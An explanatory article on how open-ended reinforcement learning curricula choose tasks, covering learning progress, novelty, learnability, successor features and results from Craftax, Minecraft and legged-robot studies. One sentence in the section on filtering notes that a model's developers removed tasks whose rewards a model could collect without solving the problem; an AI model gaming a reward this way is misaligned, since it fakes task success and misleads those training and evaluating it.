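# Novelty, diversity and learnability as criteria for choosing tasks in open-ended reinforcement learning

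## The problem of choosing the next task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated landscape, and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. In the field's best-known successes, the designers chose the task in advance, such as winning at Go or scoring points in an Atari game. In open-ended learning, new tasks keep arriving and nobody sets a final one, so something must repeatedly choose what the agent trains on next. Researchers have tried to define open-endedness formally, but papers such as *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) commonly use the term more loosely to mean training without a predefined final objective.

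A curriculum is a rule for deciding which tasks the agent trains on, and when. Most curricula are based on some mixture of how much a task differs from those the agent has already seen, whether the agent can learn it now, and whether it is worth learning. Researchers have found it hard to define a computable measure of any of these, and the measures they have proposed give conflicting results even in simple cases.

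### Agents, returns and success rates

At every step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, following a rule called the policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. One run from start to end is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, defines the central problem as finding the policy with the highest expected return. Many systems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that the agent gains more by earning them sooner. With a factor of 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

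The value function is a forecast of the average return an agent will get from a given situation if it keeps following its current policy. Agents often learn this function alongside the policy.

A task is a situation plus a rule for success. Collecting five pieces of wood in a forest is a task, and so is crossing rough ground without falling. Some tasks share a world and differ only in the goal, while others differ in terrain or rules. In papers on generating such worlds by computer, "level" often means the same as "task".

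The success rate p is the fraction of the current agent's attempts at a task that succeed. In a goal-conditioned problem, as Murphy defines it, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. If reaching the goal also ends the episode and there is no discounting, every attempt returns either 1 or 0, so the average return is p. A perfect value function would then predict p at the start of an attempt.

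### Why random practice wastes effort

The simplest curriculum is uniform sampling, which picks training tasks at random with equal probability. When a program generates the tasks at random, researchers call this domain randomisation. Uniform sampling takes almost no computation. Because it ignores the agent's record, quirks in that record can't distort the choice of tasks, but it also can't favour tasks that suit the agent's current ability.

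Many learning algorithms compare the return that followed an action with the return the value function predicted, and push the policy towards actions that did better than predicted. If the agent has mastered a task, the prediction and the return are both 1, and if the task is hopeless, both are 0, so in either case the policy hardly changes. The comparison becomes informative when attempts at the same task have different outcomes. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) makes the point for learning in general: an agent has nothing more to learn from a challenge it can already solve, and is unlikely to get informative experience from one far beyond its abilities. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Beam model required that a group of attempts at a training task earn neither mostly zero rewards nor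 mostly full ones.

The effort that uniform sampling wastes depends on the pool of tasks. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, trained agents on 256 goals in Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat in a randomly generated world. The goals ranged from holding one piece of wood to reaching the lowest of nine floors. At the end of training, even their most successful agent had some success on only 41.3% of the goals. If that agent then drew its goals uniformly, nearly six in ten would be goals it never achieved in testing.

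Walking robots show the same dependence. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots under fourteen curricula on random terrain with slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks. They set the range of terrain to suit one robot, the W01-TEK, so that random levels were neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for it. On that robot, agents trained with uniform sampling did nearly as well as those trained with the best curriculum, solving 84.5% of a set of moderate test levels against 91.2%. Much of the same terrain was too hard for another robot, the Go1, and its agents solved 34.9% with uniform sampling, against 64.0% with the best curriculum.

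Practising only the target task can fail even when the task is learnable. Pappalardo and colleagues tried this with four difficult Craftax goals, and the agents finished with zero success on all four. Other ways of dividing the same budget of about 1.5 billion steps raised success to 44% on reaching the Dungeon, the first floor below ground, and 79% on placing a furnace.

### Six tasks to choose from

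A hypothetical agent in a game of this kind has six tasks that it might practise next. The table gives its success rate on each task at an earlier point in training and now.

| Task | Earlier success rate | Current success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A. Collect wood | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B. Collect five pieces of wood | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C. Make a stone pickaxe | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| D. Collect wood, then place a table | 0.80 | 0.85 |
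| E. Find a diamond (possible, never yet done) | 0 | 0 |
| F. Guess a hidden coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Few people would choose A as the next task. The agent has improved most at B, but B is more of what it does in A. The agent still fails at C most of the time but has begun to make progress, and a stone pickaxe may let it reach parts of the game that it can't reach with bare hands. D combines a mastered skill with another one, and whether it counts as a new task depends on the definition. E may be what the designer cares about most, but the agent has never seen a success to learn from. F has the success rate of a half-learned skill, but no amount of practice will raise it above one half.

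The table also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it treats the success rates as exact. A real system estimates them from a limited number of attempts. An agent whose true rate on C stayed at 0.05 would still succeed three or more times in twenty attempts about 7.5% of the time, matching or exceeding the 0.15 in the right-hand column by luck.

### Is it new, can the agent learn it, is it worth learning?

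A method needs an archive of earlier tasks and a distance measure to determine whether a task is new. Novelty is a candidate task's distance from the tasks already seen or mastered. Diversity is a property of a whole set of tasks, and a set can be diverse even if no task in it is far from its neighbours.

A task is learnable if training on it now would improve the agent. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this from improvability, a weaker condition that requires only that the agent does not yet fully succeed at the task. An agent can have plenty of room to improve on a task and still learn nothing from it, as may happen with E if the agent never happens to find a diamond. Jiang and colleagues also require tasks to be consistent, meaning that the right behaviour in one task should not contradict the right behaviour in another.

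A task can pass both tests and still be pointless. A computer can produce endless new, learnable puzzles that bear on nothing anyone wants done. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose to choose the task m that maximises

learning potential(m) + a × (distance of m from tasks already found) − b × (distance of m from tasks people care about)

where a and b are positive weights (b can differ from one valued task to another). They call the last term grounding. The formula is a plan for a method, because they do not settle how to compute learning potential or either distance, and most of the difficulty lies there. Interestingness, a word that researchers use for the judgement that a task is both new and worth learning, covers similar ground.

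Even if no person wants a task done for its own sake, it can be worth practising because it changes what the agent can do, or can learn later, on other tasks. Pappalardo and colleagues express the aim of a curriculum as the sum of the final agent's performance on all tasks, weighted by each task's importance. Under this aim, it is right to train on whichever task is about to improve most if all tasks matter equally, practice on one leaves performance on the others unchanged, and practice does not affect what the agent can learn afterwards. An agent that uses one neural network for everything will rarely meet the last two conditions. In their experiment on holding 64 pieces of wood at once, the curricula that gave no credit for benefits to other tasks never produced a success. A curriculum that also valued practice for its benefit to other goals, as predicted by a language model, spent much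 of its early effort on smaller amounts of wood and reached a 17% success rate.

Researchers cannot directly measure, when choosing a task, how much training on it will benefit later learning. They could run the full training under each candidate curriculum and compare the results, but this would take many times more compute, so they use proxies instead. All learnability scores are competing estimates of this benefit. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, distinguishes the distal objective, lasting improvement, from the proximal ones that curricula optimise, such as intermediate difficulty. *TeachMyAgent* (2021), a benchmark of seven curriculum methods, also starts from the need for proxies.

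### Sampling, filtering and rewarding

A criterion can enter training at three places, and the demands on it differ.

The simplest way to use a score is to sample from a pool of existing tasks, with the score setting how often the agent meets each one. Pappalardo and colleagues drew 64 goals at each decision and gave at least a tenth of the probability to uniform sampling, so that goals with poor scores could still be chosen. Such sampling changes the order and frequency of the agent's experiences, as Jiang and colleagues point out, but it cannot add new tasks to the pool.

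When a program or a language model keeps proposing new tasks, the criterion can be used to filter them. *AgentEvolver* (2025), a system for training software agents, drops proposals that are too similar to existing tasks, then runs a reference solution to check that each remaining task can be carried out. Filtering often happens before the agent has practised a task, so it relies on less evidence than sampling does. It also has to remove broken tasks. The Beam developers looked for missing instructions and for rewards that a model could collect without solving the problem, and they removed a task when a training run revealed a new way to collect its reward like this.

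The third use of the score is to reward a second model, the generator or proposer, which learns to invent tasks that score well for the solver, the model in training. *GenEnv* (2025) rewards its generator with exp(−β(p − 0.5)²), where p is the fraction of a batch of task variations that the agent solves and β is a positive constant. The reward is highest when the agent solves half of the batch. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a similar arrangement in which proposers get the highest reward for problems that the solver sometimes but not always solves. An error in the criterion matters more here than in a sampler, because a sampler can only pick too many of the wrong tasks from a fixed stock, while a generator can learn to produce more of them.

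### How to test a criterion

When a new score is used to choose tasks, the agent's success rate can climb throughout training even if the agent learns nothing, because the curriculum may be choosing easier tasks. For example, if the agent in the table is frozen at its earlier success rates, it averages 0.48 across all six tasks. If the curriculum then drifts towards A, B and D, the average on the selected tasks rises to 0.78. The training success rate can also hide learning. If a curriculum always chooses tasks the agent solves half the time, the rate stays near 0.5 throughout training, however much the agent learns.

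A criterion that favours recent failures will also seem to produce improvement in an agent that has learned nothing. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of 2,000 levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and each attempted four times. By luck, some levels show no successes and others show four, and the quarter with the lowest observed success rates averages 0.19. On a second try, that quarter would average about 0.5. To avoid this distortion, they ranked the levels on one set of episodes and scored them on another.

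A fair test of a criterion measures the agent on tasks that the criterion did not choose. It gives every curriculum the same learner and training budget, so that any difference comes from the choice of tasks. It also includes uniform sampling as a baseline, which shows whether the criterion helps at all. Jiang and colleagues describe uniform sampling as a teacher that gets the same payoff from every task. Pappalardo and colleagues followed this design and tested each of the 256 goals in 128 separate episodes, whether or not the curriculum had favoured it.

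Gilewicz and colleagues also tested their robots on seven families of structured terrain that no method had trained on. On three of the five robots, the curriculum that did best on random levels did not do best on the unfamiliar terrain. On one of these robots, Barkour, a method that replays levels with a high p(1−p) score (the success rate times the failure rate) solved only 31.1% of the random levels, while the best method solved 60.1%. On the unfamiliar terrain, the replay method came first with 45.2%.

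Their study also shows that uniform sampling is not always a sufficient baseline. On the Go1, a curriculum that scored random levels and replayed the high scorers solved 45.9% of the random test levels, compared with 34.9% for uniform sampling. But a control that drew random levels from very easy terrain, without scoring them, solved 61.6%. On unfamiliar terrain, the curriculum and the control performed about equally, at 38.3% and 38.6%. So on this robot, an easy start helped at least as much as the score. The result was different on Barkour, where the easy start reached only 28.3% on unfamiliar terrain, far behind the p(1−p) method.

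Comparisons on equal budgets also depend on which simulation steps are counted. Curricula that score levels before training on them spent a fifth to a quarter of their steps on scoring, and Gilewicz and colleagues included those steps in the budget. Some other methods train a second agent to estimate how well an agent could do on a level. Gilewicz and colleagues did not count the second agent's steps, so these methods simulated twice as many steps as the rest.

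Many papers offer weaker evidence. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026), on training a robot arm, compares its curriculum only with no curriculum and measures success during training rather than on a separate benchmark, and lists both as limitations. Its best runs on a cabinet task reached 89.1%, while roughly a fifth of the runs ended at about half the typical success rate. Results vary this much often enough that one or two runs per method prove little. On the Go2, another of the walking robots, in some runs the robot never learned to walk, and a curriculum that averaged 28.0% over five runs had a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

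## Choosing tasks on which the agent is improving, from 1991

Learning progress is the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. Curricula based on it give more practice to tasks where this rate is changing, on the assumption that the agent will benefit from more practice on a task it has just begun to learn. The idea came from earlier research on curiosity, where the problem was how to stop a learning program from wasting time on randomness.

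### Rewarding improvement in prediction

Around 1990, several researchers gave their agents a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe after each action. Many systems collected training data for the model by acting at random. Jürgen Schmidhuber at first suggested rewarding the agent whenever the model's prediction was wrong, so that the agent would seek out situations the model could not yet predict. This fails when part of the environment is random, because predictions about that part stay wrong however long the model trains, and the agent keeps going back there for the reward.

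Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, proposed rewarding an agent for reductions in its world model's prediction error. A second network learns to estimate how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation, and the agent receives a reward proportional to the latest increase in that estimated reliability. The reward fades where the model is already accurate, and also where the environment is random, because the estimated error there settles at a high value. In a simulated world of 100 states that mixed deterministic and random reactions, the model's error on the deterministic ones fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

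Comparing a robot's recent prediction error with its earlier error can give a false measure of progress when the robot changes activities. If it stops trying to grip an object, whose behaviour it predicts badly, and starts turning its head, whose effects it predicts well, its average error falls and the system rewards the switch, although the robot has learned nothing. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) dealt with this by measuring progress separately for each kind of situation. The method splits the space of situations and actions into regions as experience accumulates, and records past prediction errors separately for each region. Progress in a region is the fall in its average error over recent experience. The robot usually takes the action that leads into the region with the most progress.

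They tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy and could set its wheel speeds and emit a sound. Low sounds made the toy move at random. High sounds made it jump to the robot, which is easy to predict. Sounds in the middle range made it stand still, so its distance from the robot depended on the wheel speeds in a complicated but learnable way. After about 250 steps of random behaviour, the robot concentrated on the high sounds, then moved on to the middle range, and it rarely made the low ones. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the middle range about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. In a typical run, though, the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions or so, because the other robot spent that time on the high sounds.

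### Why a falling success rate counts as progress

Choosing tasks for a curriculum requires the same measure, calculated from the success rate or the return instead of the prediction error. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) trains a model, called the student, on tasks chosen by an algorithm, called the teacher. The teacher picks each task from a list, records how much the student's score on it has changed since the student last practised it, and favours the tasks with the steepest learning curves. The researcher no longer has to rank the tasks by difficulty or decide what score counts as mastery.

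When a neural network trains mostly on one task, it often gets worse at others. A teacher that chooses tasks only by gains in performance would then avoid the tasks that need practice. Matiisen and colleagues therefore used the absolute value of the change in performance, so that a task on which the student is getting worse receives as much attention as one on which it is improving. In their experiments on teaching a recurrent network to add decimal numbers, this improved almost every version of the teacher.

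They also built a five-step curriculum of Minecraft mazes, from a single room to four rooms separated by lava and walls. Agents trained only on the last step made no progress, and those that sampled the steps uniformly learned slowly. The teacher did about as well as a curriculum tuned by hand. On the addition task, when the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat. No one method of estimating the slope of the learning curve was always best, and each result comes from three runs.

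Some environments have no fixed list of tasks. A terrain generator, for example, may take the height and spacing of obstacles as continuous settings, so the agent never meets the same course twice. The method in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) estimates progress after each attempt by finding the earlier task with the most similar settings and taking the absolute difference between the two returns. It then fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell-shaped clusters) to the last 250 tasks and their progress values. It picks one new task in five at random and samples the rest mostly from the clusters with high average progress.

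They compared this with an adapted version of *R-IAC* (Baranès and Oudeyer, 2009), a method developed from the earlier robot work that divides the space of settings into boxes and measures progress within each box. The hardest test used a walker with legs half the usual length, for which most of the terrain was impossible. After 20 million steps, agents trained with the neighbour method had mastered 14.9% of the test courses, against 8.6% for the box method. Random sampling did significantly worse than both. A hand-made curriculum that started in the easiest terrain reached more than 20%, so knowing where the easy tasks were still helped more than estimating progress from scratch.

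Portelas and colleagues also give the main argument for choosing tasks by progress rather than by intermediate difficulty. An agent can have an intermediate success rate on a task without getting better at it, so a curriculum that aims for intermediate rates can settle on tasks where the rate never changes. The coin flip, task F in the first section's table, is such a task, with a true progress of 0.

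However, this protection depends on how progress is estimated. Suppose the neighbour method is applied to a coin-flip task, where each attempt returns 0 or 1. Two attempts differ half the time, so the average absolute difference is 0.5 although the agent has learned nothing. For any task with a constant success rate p, the average is 2p(1−p), which is highest for tasks solved half the time. Averaging many outcomes before taking the absolute value, as the box method does, removes most of this error. Returns on a walking course vary less between attempts than coin flips do, so the problem was probably milder in their experiments.

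### Learning progress in Minecraft

In the largest early test, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained agents to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request (*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*). The items ranged from dirt to things that require diamonds and a long series of tools. The agents saw low-resolution video frames and their inventory, and had five minutes for each request.

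They argue for a curriculum using a simple model, in which N tasks form a chain and the agent can learn each one only after mastering the one before. Under uniform sampling, only one attempt in N goes to the task the agent can learn now, so the agent needs at least N times as much experience per update to see that task as often as it would under the ideal curriculum.

They rejected the common approach of sampling tasks whose success rate lies between two thresholds, and used jungle planks to illustrate the problem. An agent can collect these only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of episodes, its success rate can never exceed 20%, and a curriculum with fixed thresholds may keep sampling a task the agent has already learned perfectly.

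They measured progress on each item with two running averages. The fast average moves a fraction of the way towards each new measurement of the agent's success rate, so older measurements gradually count for less. The slow average smooths the fast average in the same way and therefore lags behind it. When the success rate rises, the fast average rises above the slow one, and when the rate levels off, the gap closes.

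Before subtracting, they passed both averages through a function that stretches differences between small success rates:

f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1)

Learning progress is then the absolute value of f(fast average) − f(slow average). A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 0.19, and a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 as only 0.02. A task with a steady success rate, such as the coin flip, still scores zero whatever the rate. They reweighted progress this way because they wanted the agent to learn as many items as possible, even unreliably, and they counted an item as learned once the agent obtained it on more than 5% of requests. The averaging also detects progress late, and the reweighting offsets this by favouring tasks that the agent is only starting to learn.

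The last step turns scores into sampling probabilities. The curriculum subtracts the mean score, divides by the standard deviation and applies an S-shaped function centred about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The flat top of the S keeps one or two tasks from taking up all the training. According to the main text, about 90% of the sampling weight falls on roughly 20% of the tasks. The appendix gives a target of roughly 10% of the tasks and notes that the actual share varies with the distribution of scores.

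Each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, so Kanitscheider and colleagues ran each condition once. They reported little variation between runs. Several conditions included an exploration bonus, an extra reward for collecting items other than the one requested. The "dynamic" bonus applies only to items that the agent obtains on fewer than 10% of requests.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Exploration bonus | Items learned, of 107 |
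|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | None | 17 |
| Uniform sampling | Fixed | 43 |
| Uniform sampling | Dynamic | About 70 |
| Progress, gains only | Dynamic | 79 |
| Progress, gains and losses | Dynamic | 82 |

Most of the jump from 17 items to 82 therefore came from the bonus. With the same bonus, uniform sampling reached 70 items, and the learning-progress curriculum added about 12. This gain is still substantial because the extra items were among the hardest, including half of the golden ones and a few that need diamonds.

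When the curriculum counted only gains as progress, the agent went through cycles of forgetting and relearning. If the agent improved at a surface item such as a sapling, the curriculum sampled that item more, so the agent spent more time on the surface and got better at other surface items too. Meanwhile it lost the ability to obtain underground items, and the curriculum didn't respond because it ignored losses. The number of learned items dropped sharply, then recovered over the next 1,000 to 2,000 training updates once the curriculum detected gains underground again. Counting losses as progress as well stopped these cycles.

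### Scoring the six tasks, and the noise in the scores

The table shows both versions of the measure for the six tasks, using the earlier success rate in place of the slow average and the current rate in place of the fast average. It also gives the standard deviation of the measured change when each success rate is estimated from 25 attempts.

| Task | Change in success rate | Standard deviation of the measured change | Reweighted change |
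|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect wood | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| B. Collect five pieces of wood | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| C. Make a stone pickaxe | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| D. Collect wood, then place a table | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| E. Find a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F. Guess a hidden coin flip | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

Plain learning progress picks B because its score doesn't account for B being a minor variation on A. OMNI, a later method, tries to fix this by adding a filter for interesting tasks. The Minecraft reweighting picks C by a wide margin, but only because C is rarely solved; it doesn't take into account what a pickaxe is useful for.

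The standard deviations are as large as most of the changes. At p = 0.5, a success rate estimated from 25 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.14. In about a third of comparisons, the coin flip's success rate will seem to have risen or fallen by 0.15 or more, and a curriculum that uses the absolute change will then rank the coin flip level with B or above it.

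Reweighting shrinks the coin flip's standard deviation to about 0.06, but for a task stuck at a true success rate of 0.05 it raises the standard deviation to 0.28, almost exactly the score of C. So the method that favours C is also the one most likely to give a high score to a lucky run on a task the agent is not learning.

More attempts help, but slowly: it takes 200 per estimate to bring the coin flip's 0.14 down to 0.05. The other remedy is to compare estimates further apart in time. Kanitscheider and colleagues worked out the trade-off. If the curriculum measures the success rate with n attempts at each of two moments separated by Δt, the squared error of the estimated slope is approximately

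2σ²/(nΔt²) + c²Δt²/4

where σ² is the variance of a single attempt and c is the curvature of the true learning curve. Noise makes up the part that shrinks as Δt grows, and staleness the part that grows with it. The best Δt is (8σ²/(nc²))^(1/4), so even sixteen times as many attempts only halve it.

Recent systems still use both simple and smoothed estimates of improvement. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a curriculum for legged robots, uses the difference in average reward between two consecutive evaluations. *PAC* (2026), a curriculum for training language models, fits a straight line to each task's average reward over a window of recent steps, because a single batch may contain only a few samples of a given task.

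Some designers select tasks by recent failure instead of estimating how the agent's performance is changing. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot may be weak at a task and still not improve with another attempt. The same work describes FIND, a system that has real robots practise tasks with low recent success, and that raised success on eight tasks from 55% to 71.9%. FIND also uses a vision-language model to select feasible tasks, so it does not rely on the failure rate alone.

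### Predicting progress across thousands of goals

Keeping a success rate for each of 107 items is practical, but an agent that takes its goals in ordinary language may face thousands of goals, and it will attempt most of them too rarely to give a usable estimate. One option is to pause training at intervals and test every goal, but this takes a lot of computation. Another is to pool similar goals into groups, but then somebody has to define the groups, and progress in one group can't be used to estimate progress in the others.

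*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) predicts the agent's success rate on a goal from the goal's text. The agent is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. A separately trained copy of Flan-T5 reads the goal, and a small network on top of it outputs the probability that the agent will achieve the goal. After each batch of recent attempts, MAGELLAN adjusts the copy to fit the outcomes. Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, a success at one goal also changes the predictions for others like it. MAGELLAN stores earlier versions of the predictor and measures learning progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current prediction and an old one.

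The test environment was a text game in which the agent picks up objects and grows plants, herbivores and carnivores, with each stage depending on the one before. The game had 25,000 goals, but 80% were impossible because the scene lacked the necessary objects, and only about 25 involved carnivores. Each method was tested in eight runs, across 500,000 training episodes. Among the methods that did not use expert groupings of goals, only the new one reached a 90% success rate in every category. Uniform sampling and measuring progress separately for each goal both failed to reach that level.

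A version with groups defined by the researchers learned even faster than the one with the learned predictor. It explored by picking groups at random, and one group held all the impossible goals, so it could rule out 20,000 goals after sampling from that group, whereas the learned predictor explored goals one at a time.

The predictor generalised well to goals that the agent had never practised. Its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, close to the 0.09 of the expert groups. A method that tracks each goal separately has to assume a success rate of zero for a new goal, and was off by 0.53. For the carnivore goals, which the agent had mastered least, the predictor's error was 0.30.

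Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals with new ones during training. When the agent was in the middle of learning about carnivores, the predictor treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and training continued about as well as with the expert groups. When the agent was not improving on anything, none of the methods had any progress to follow at first, and the expert groups found new opportunities for progress sooner.

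### What practice on one task does for the others

A score of zero everywhere is an extreme case of a general weakness. All these methods value practice on a task by what has recently happened to the success rate on that task. Pappalardo and colleagues compared this rule with the best possible choice. Starting from their aim, the importance-weighted performance of the final agent, they write the value of giving the next unit of training to task m as the sum of

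- the expected progress on m, times the importance of m
- the expected progress on every other task, each times its importance
- the progress on all tasks that the rest of training can be expected to bring, if the agent practises m now.

Under the three conditions given in the first section, all tasks are equally important and the last two lines are the same whichever task the agent practises. The optimal choice is then always the task with the most expected progress.

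The assumption that all tasks are equally important fails when a designer has a particular goal in mind, but multiplying the progress on each task by its importance easily fixes this. The other two assumptions, that training on one task doesn't affect other tasks or later learning, are harder to drop. When one network handles every task, an update from collecting wood also changes how the agent behaves when asked for stone, for better or worse. And an agent that learns to make a pickaxe may not immediately get better at finding diamonds, but it becomes able to learn to find them.

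Even under all three conditions, a curriculum can only use past progress to choose tasks. Its estimate of that progress is noisy and describes an earlier version of the agent. The estimate is always zero for tasks the agent has never solved, so it cannot distinguish a task the agent is ready to learn from one far beyond its ability. In the table, E scores zero now and would have scored zero on the first day of training.

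Pappalardo and colleagues filled these gaps with a language model's judgements, collected once before training. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a long description of Craftax, the learner and the goals. For every ordered pair of the 256 goals, they asked whether learning the first would help with the second, either directly or by making later practice more productive. They asked each question five times with the goals in different orders, and the strength of a link is the fraction of answers that included it.

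A goal's downstream potential is the sum of its predicted benefits for goals that the agent has not yet mastered. To predict each benefit, the method finds the strongest path of at most two links to that goal, then multiplies together the strengths along the path and a factor of 0.3 for each link. To score a goal, the method scales its importance and downstream potential to comparable sizes, adds them, and multiplies the sum by the square root of the goal's absolute progress.

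Suppose the designer of the six-task game cares only about the diamond, task E. Learning progress weighted by importance is then zero for every task, because the agent has made no progress on E and the other tasks have zero importance, so the curriculum samples tasks uniformly. Now suppose the language model links C to E with strength 0.8, D to C with 1, and B to C with 0.5. The downstream potentials are then 0.24 for C, 0.072 for D and 0.036 for B. Multiplying these by the square root of progress gives C 72% of the practice that this score allocates, D 15% and B 13%. These links are invented, but the example shows how the method can direct practice towards a goal that the agent has never achieved.

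The method also estimates readiness for goals that the agent solves at most 5% of the time. For each goal, the language model either judged it learnable from scratch or named up to three other goals that the agent should be able to achieve first. The readiness of a goal is the agent's average success rate on the goals named. If the model had named only the stone pickaxe as a prerequisite for diamonds, E would have a readiness of 0.15. The full method allocates 80% of the agent's practice by progress and downstream potential, 10% by readiness and 10% uniformly. It models only the benefits of practice, so it does not penalise a goal whose practice harms performance on other goals.

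The difference was large when there was a single target goal. As reported earlier, the full method's success rates, averaged over five runs, were 44% on the Dungeon, 79% on the furnace and 17% on 64 pieces of wood. Learning progress without the language model's estimates ended at 2% on the Dungeon and zero on the other two. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods finished with similar success rates, but the full method reached 50% sooner in every pair of runs. Downstream potential accounted for most of the gain. The readiness estimate often led to earlier improvement, but delayed it on the furnace and did not consistently raise the final success rate.

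The comparison makes the full method look somewhat better than it is. When all the importance is on the target, plain learning progress ignores progress on every other goal, so it can do little except sample those goals at random until the target starts to improve. Pappalardo and colleagues also tested a version with shuffled goal labels in the graph of links, and it kept some of the benefit. In this version's successful Dungeon and furnace runs, the shuffled graph happened to give high potential to a real prerequisite, such as making a wooden pickaxe before the furnace.

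With all 256 goals equally important, the advantage was smaller. Learning progress and the full method both beat uniform sampling and a curriculum based on intermediate difficulty. For an agent limited to the game's basic actions, the full method learned a little faster at first, but learning progress alone caught up by the end and achieved nearly the same set of goals. The full method stayed ahead only for an agent that could also use its learned behaviour for other goals as a subroutine. This agent's average success rate was 31.3% with the full method and 25.5% with learning progress alone, and it had some success on 41.3% and 31.6% of the goals respectively. Such an agent can use skills from one goal more directly on the next, so it gains more from a curriculum that can predict which skills will be reused.

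## Testing whether known skills already cover a task, from 2016

B, a minor variation on A, scored highest on learning progress. Another line of research counts a task as new only if no combination of the agent's mastered skills solves it. To apply this test, the agent has to predict how well those skills would do on an unfamiliar task without training on it.

### Tasks as weightings of shared features

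Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks that share an environment and differ only in their rewards. They describe each step by a list of features, written φ, such as whether the agent has just picked up wood or stone. A task is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the reward at each step is the weighted sum φ · w. With these two features, the weights (1, 0) reward wood alone, (0.5, 0.5) reward both equally, and (1, −1) reward wood and penalize stone.

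The agent keeps a library of skills, which are policies it learned on earlier tasks. For each skill it also learns successor features, written ψ, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes a given action now and follows that skill afterwards. They obey the same recursive equation as a value function, with features in place of rewards, so standard algorithms can learn them. The value of the skill on any task is ψ · w. If a skill is expected to yield 6 pieces of wood and 1 stone, its value is 6 for a task with weights (1, 0), 3.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 5 for (1, −1). The agent can calculate these values without trying the skill on any of the three tasks.

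To combine skills, Barreto and colleagues use a rule they call generalised policy improvement. In situation s, the agent takes the action a that maximises

max over skills i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w

The agent repeats this calculation at every step, so it can switch from one skill to another. If the value estimates are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every skill in the library, and better than all of them when different skills are best in different situations.

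They also proved a limit on how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible one for a task with weights w:

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest learned task's weights + ε)

Here γ is the discount factor, φ_max is the largest norm of the feature vector at any step, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. An agent should therefore do well on a task if it has learned a similar one. Barreto and colleagues suggest saving memory by storing a new skill only when its task is further than some threshold from every task in the library. This is a novelty test with the library as its archive, and the bound relates distance to performance.

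The bound is loose, though. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 200. If φ_max is 1 and the nearest learned task is 0.1 away, the bound allows a loss of 20, compared with a return of 100 for an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step. At a distance of 0.5, it allows a loss of 100. Distance can also exaggerate novelty. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart, but the same behaviour is best for both. A very small distance therefore shows that known skills cover a task, but a large distance does not show that a new skill is needed.

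In practice the combination did much better than the bound guarantees. In one experiment the agent crossed four rooms to a goal, picking up objects of three kinds. The value of each kind changed every 20,000 steps, which made 250 tasks. Agents with successor features got more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies in a different way, and that method got about twice the return of ordinary learning without transfer. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had 12 target positions, and the agent trained on only four. While it practised one target, its performance also rose on the others, including the eight it never trained on. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built the test tasks into the features.

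### Picking the task with the largest possible gap

Barreto and colleagues' agent took its tasks in the order they arrived. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, used successor features to choose the next task. They adapted Optimistic Linear Support, an algorithm for problems with several competing objectives, and considered only nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

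Averaged over starting situations, a skill's successor features are a fixed list of totals. With two features, the skill's value therefore plots as a straight line as the weights shift from one feature to the other. The best known value on each task is the upper edge of these lines, which bends wherever one skill overtakes another. By a theorem from 1988, the gap between the best achievable value and the best known value is largest at one of these bends, so the algorithm only needs to consider the tasks there.

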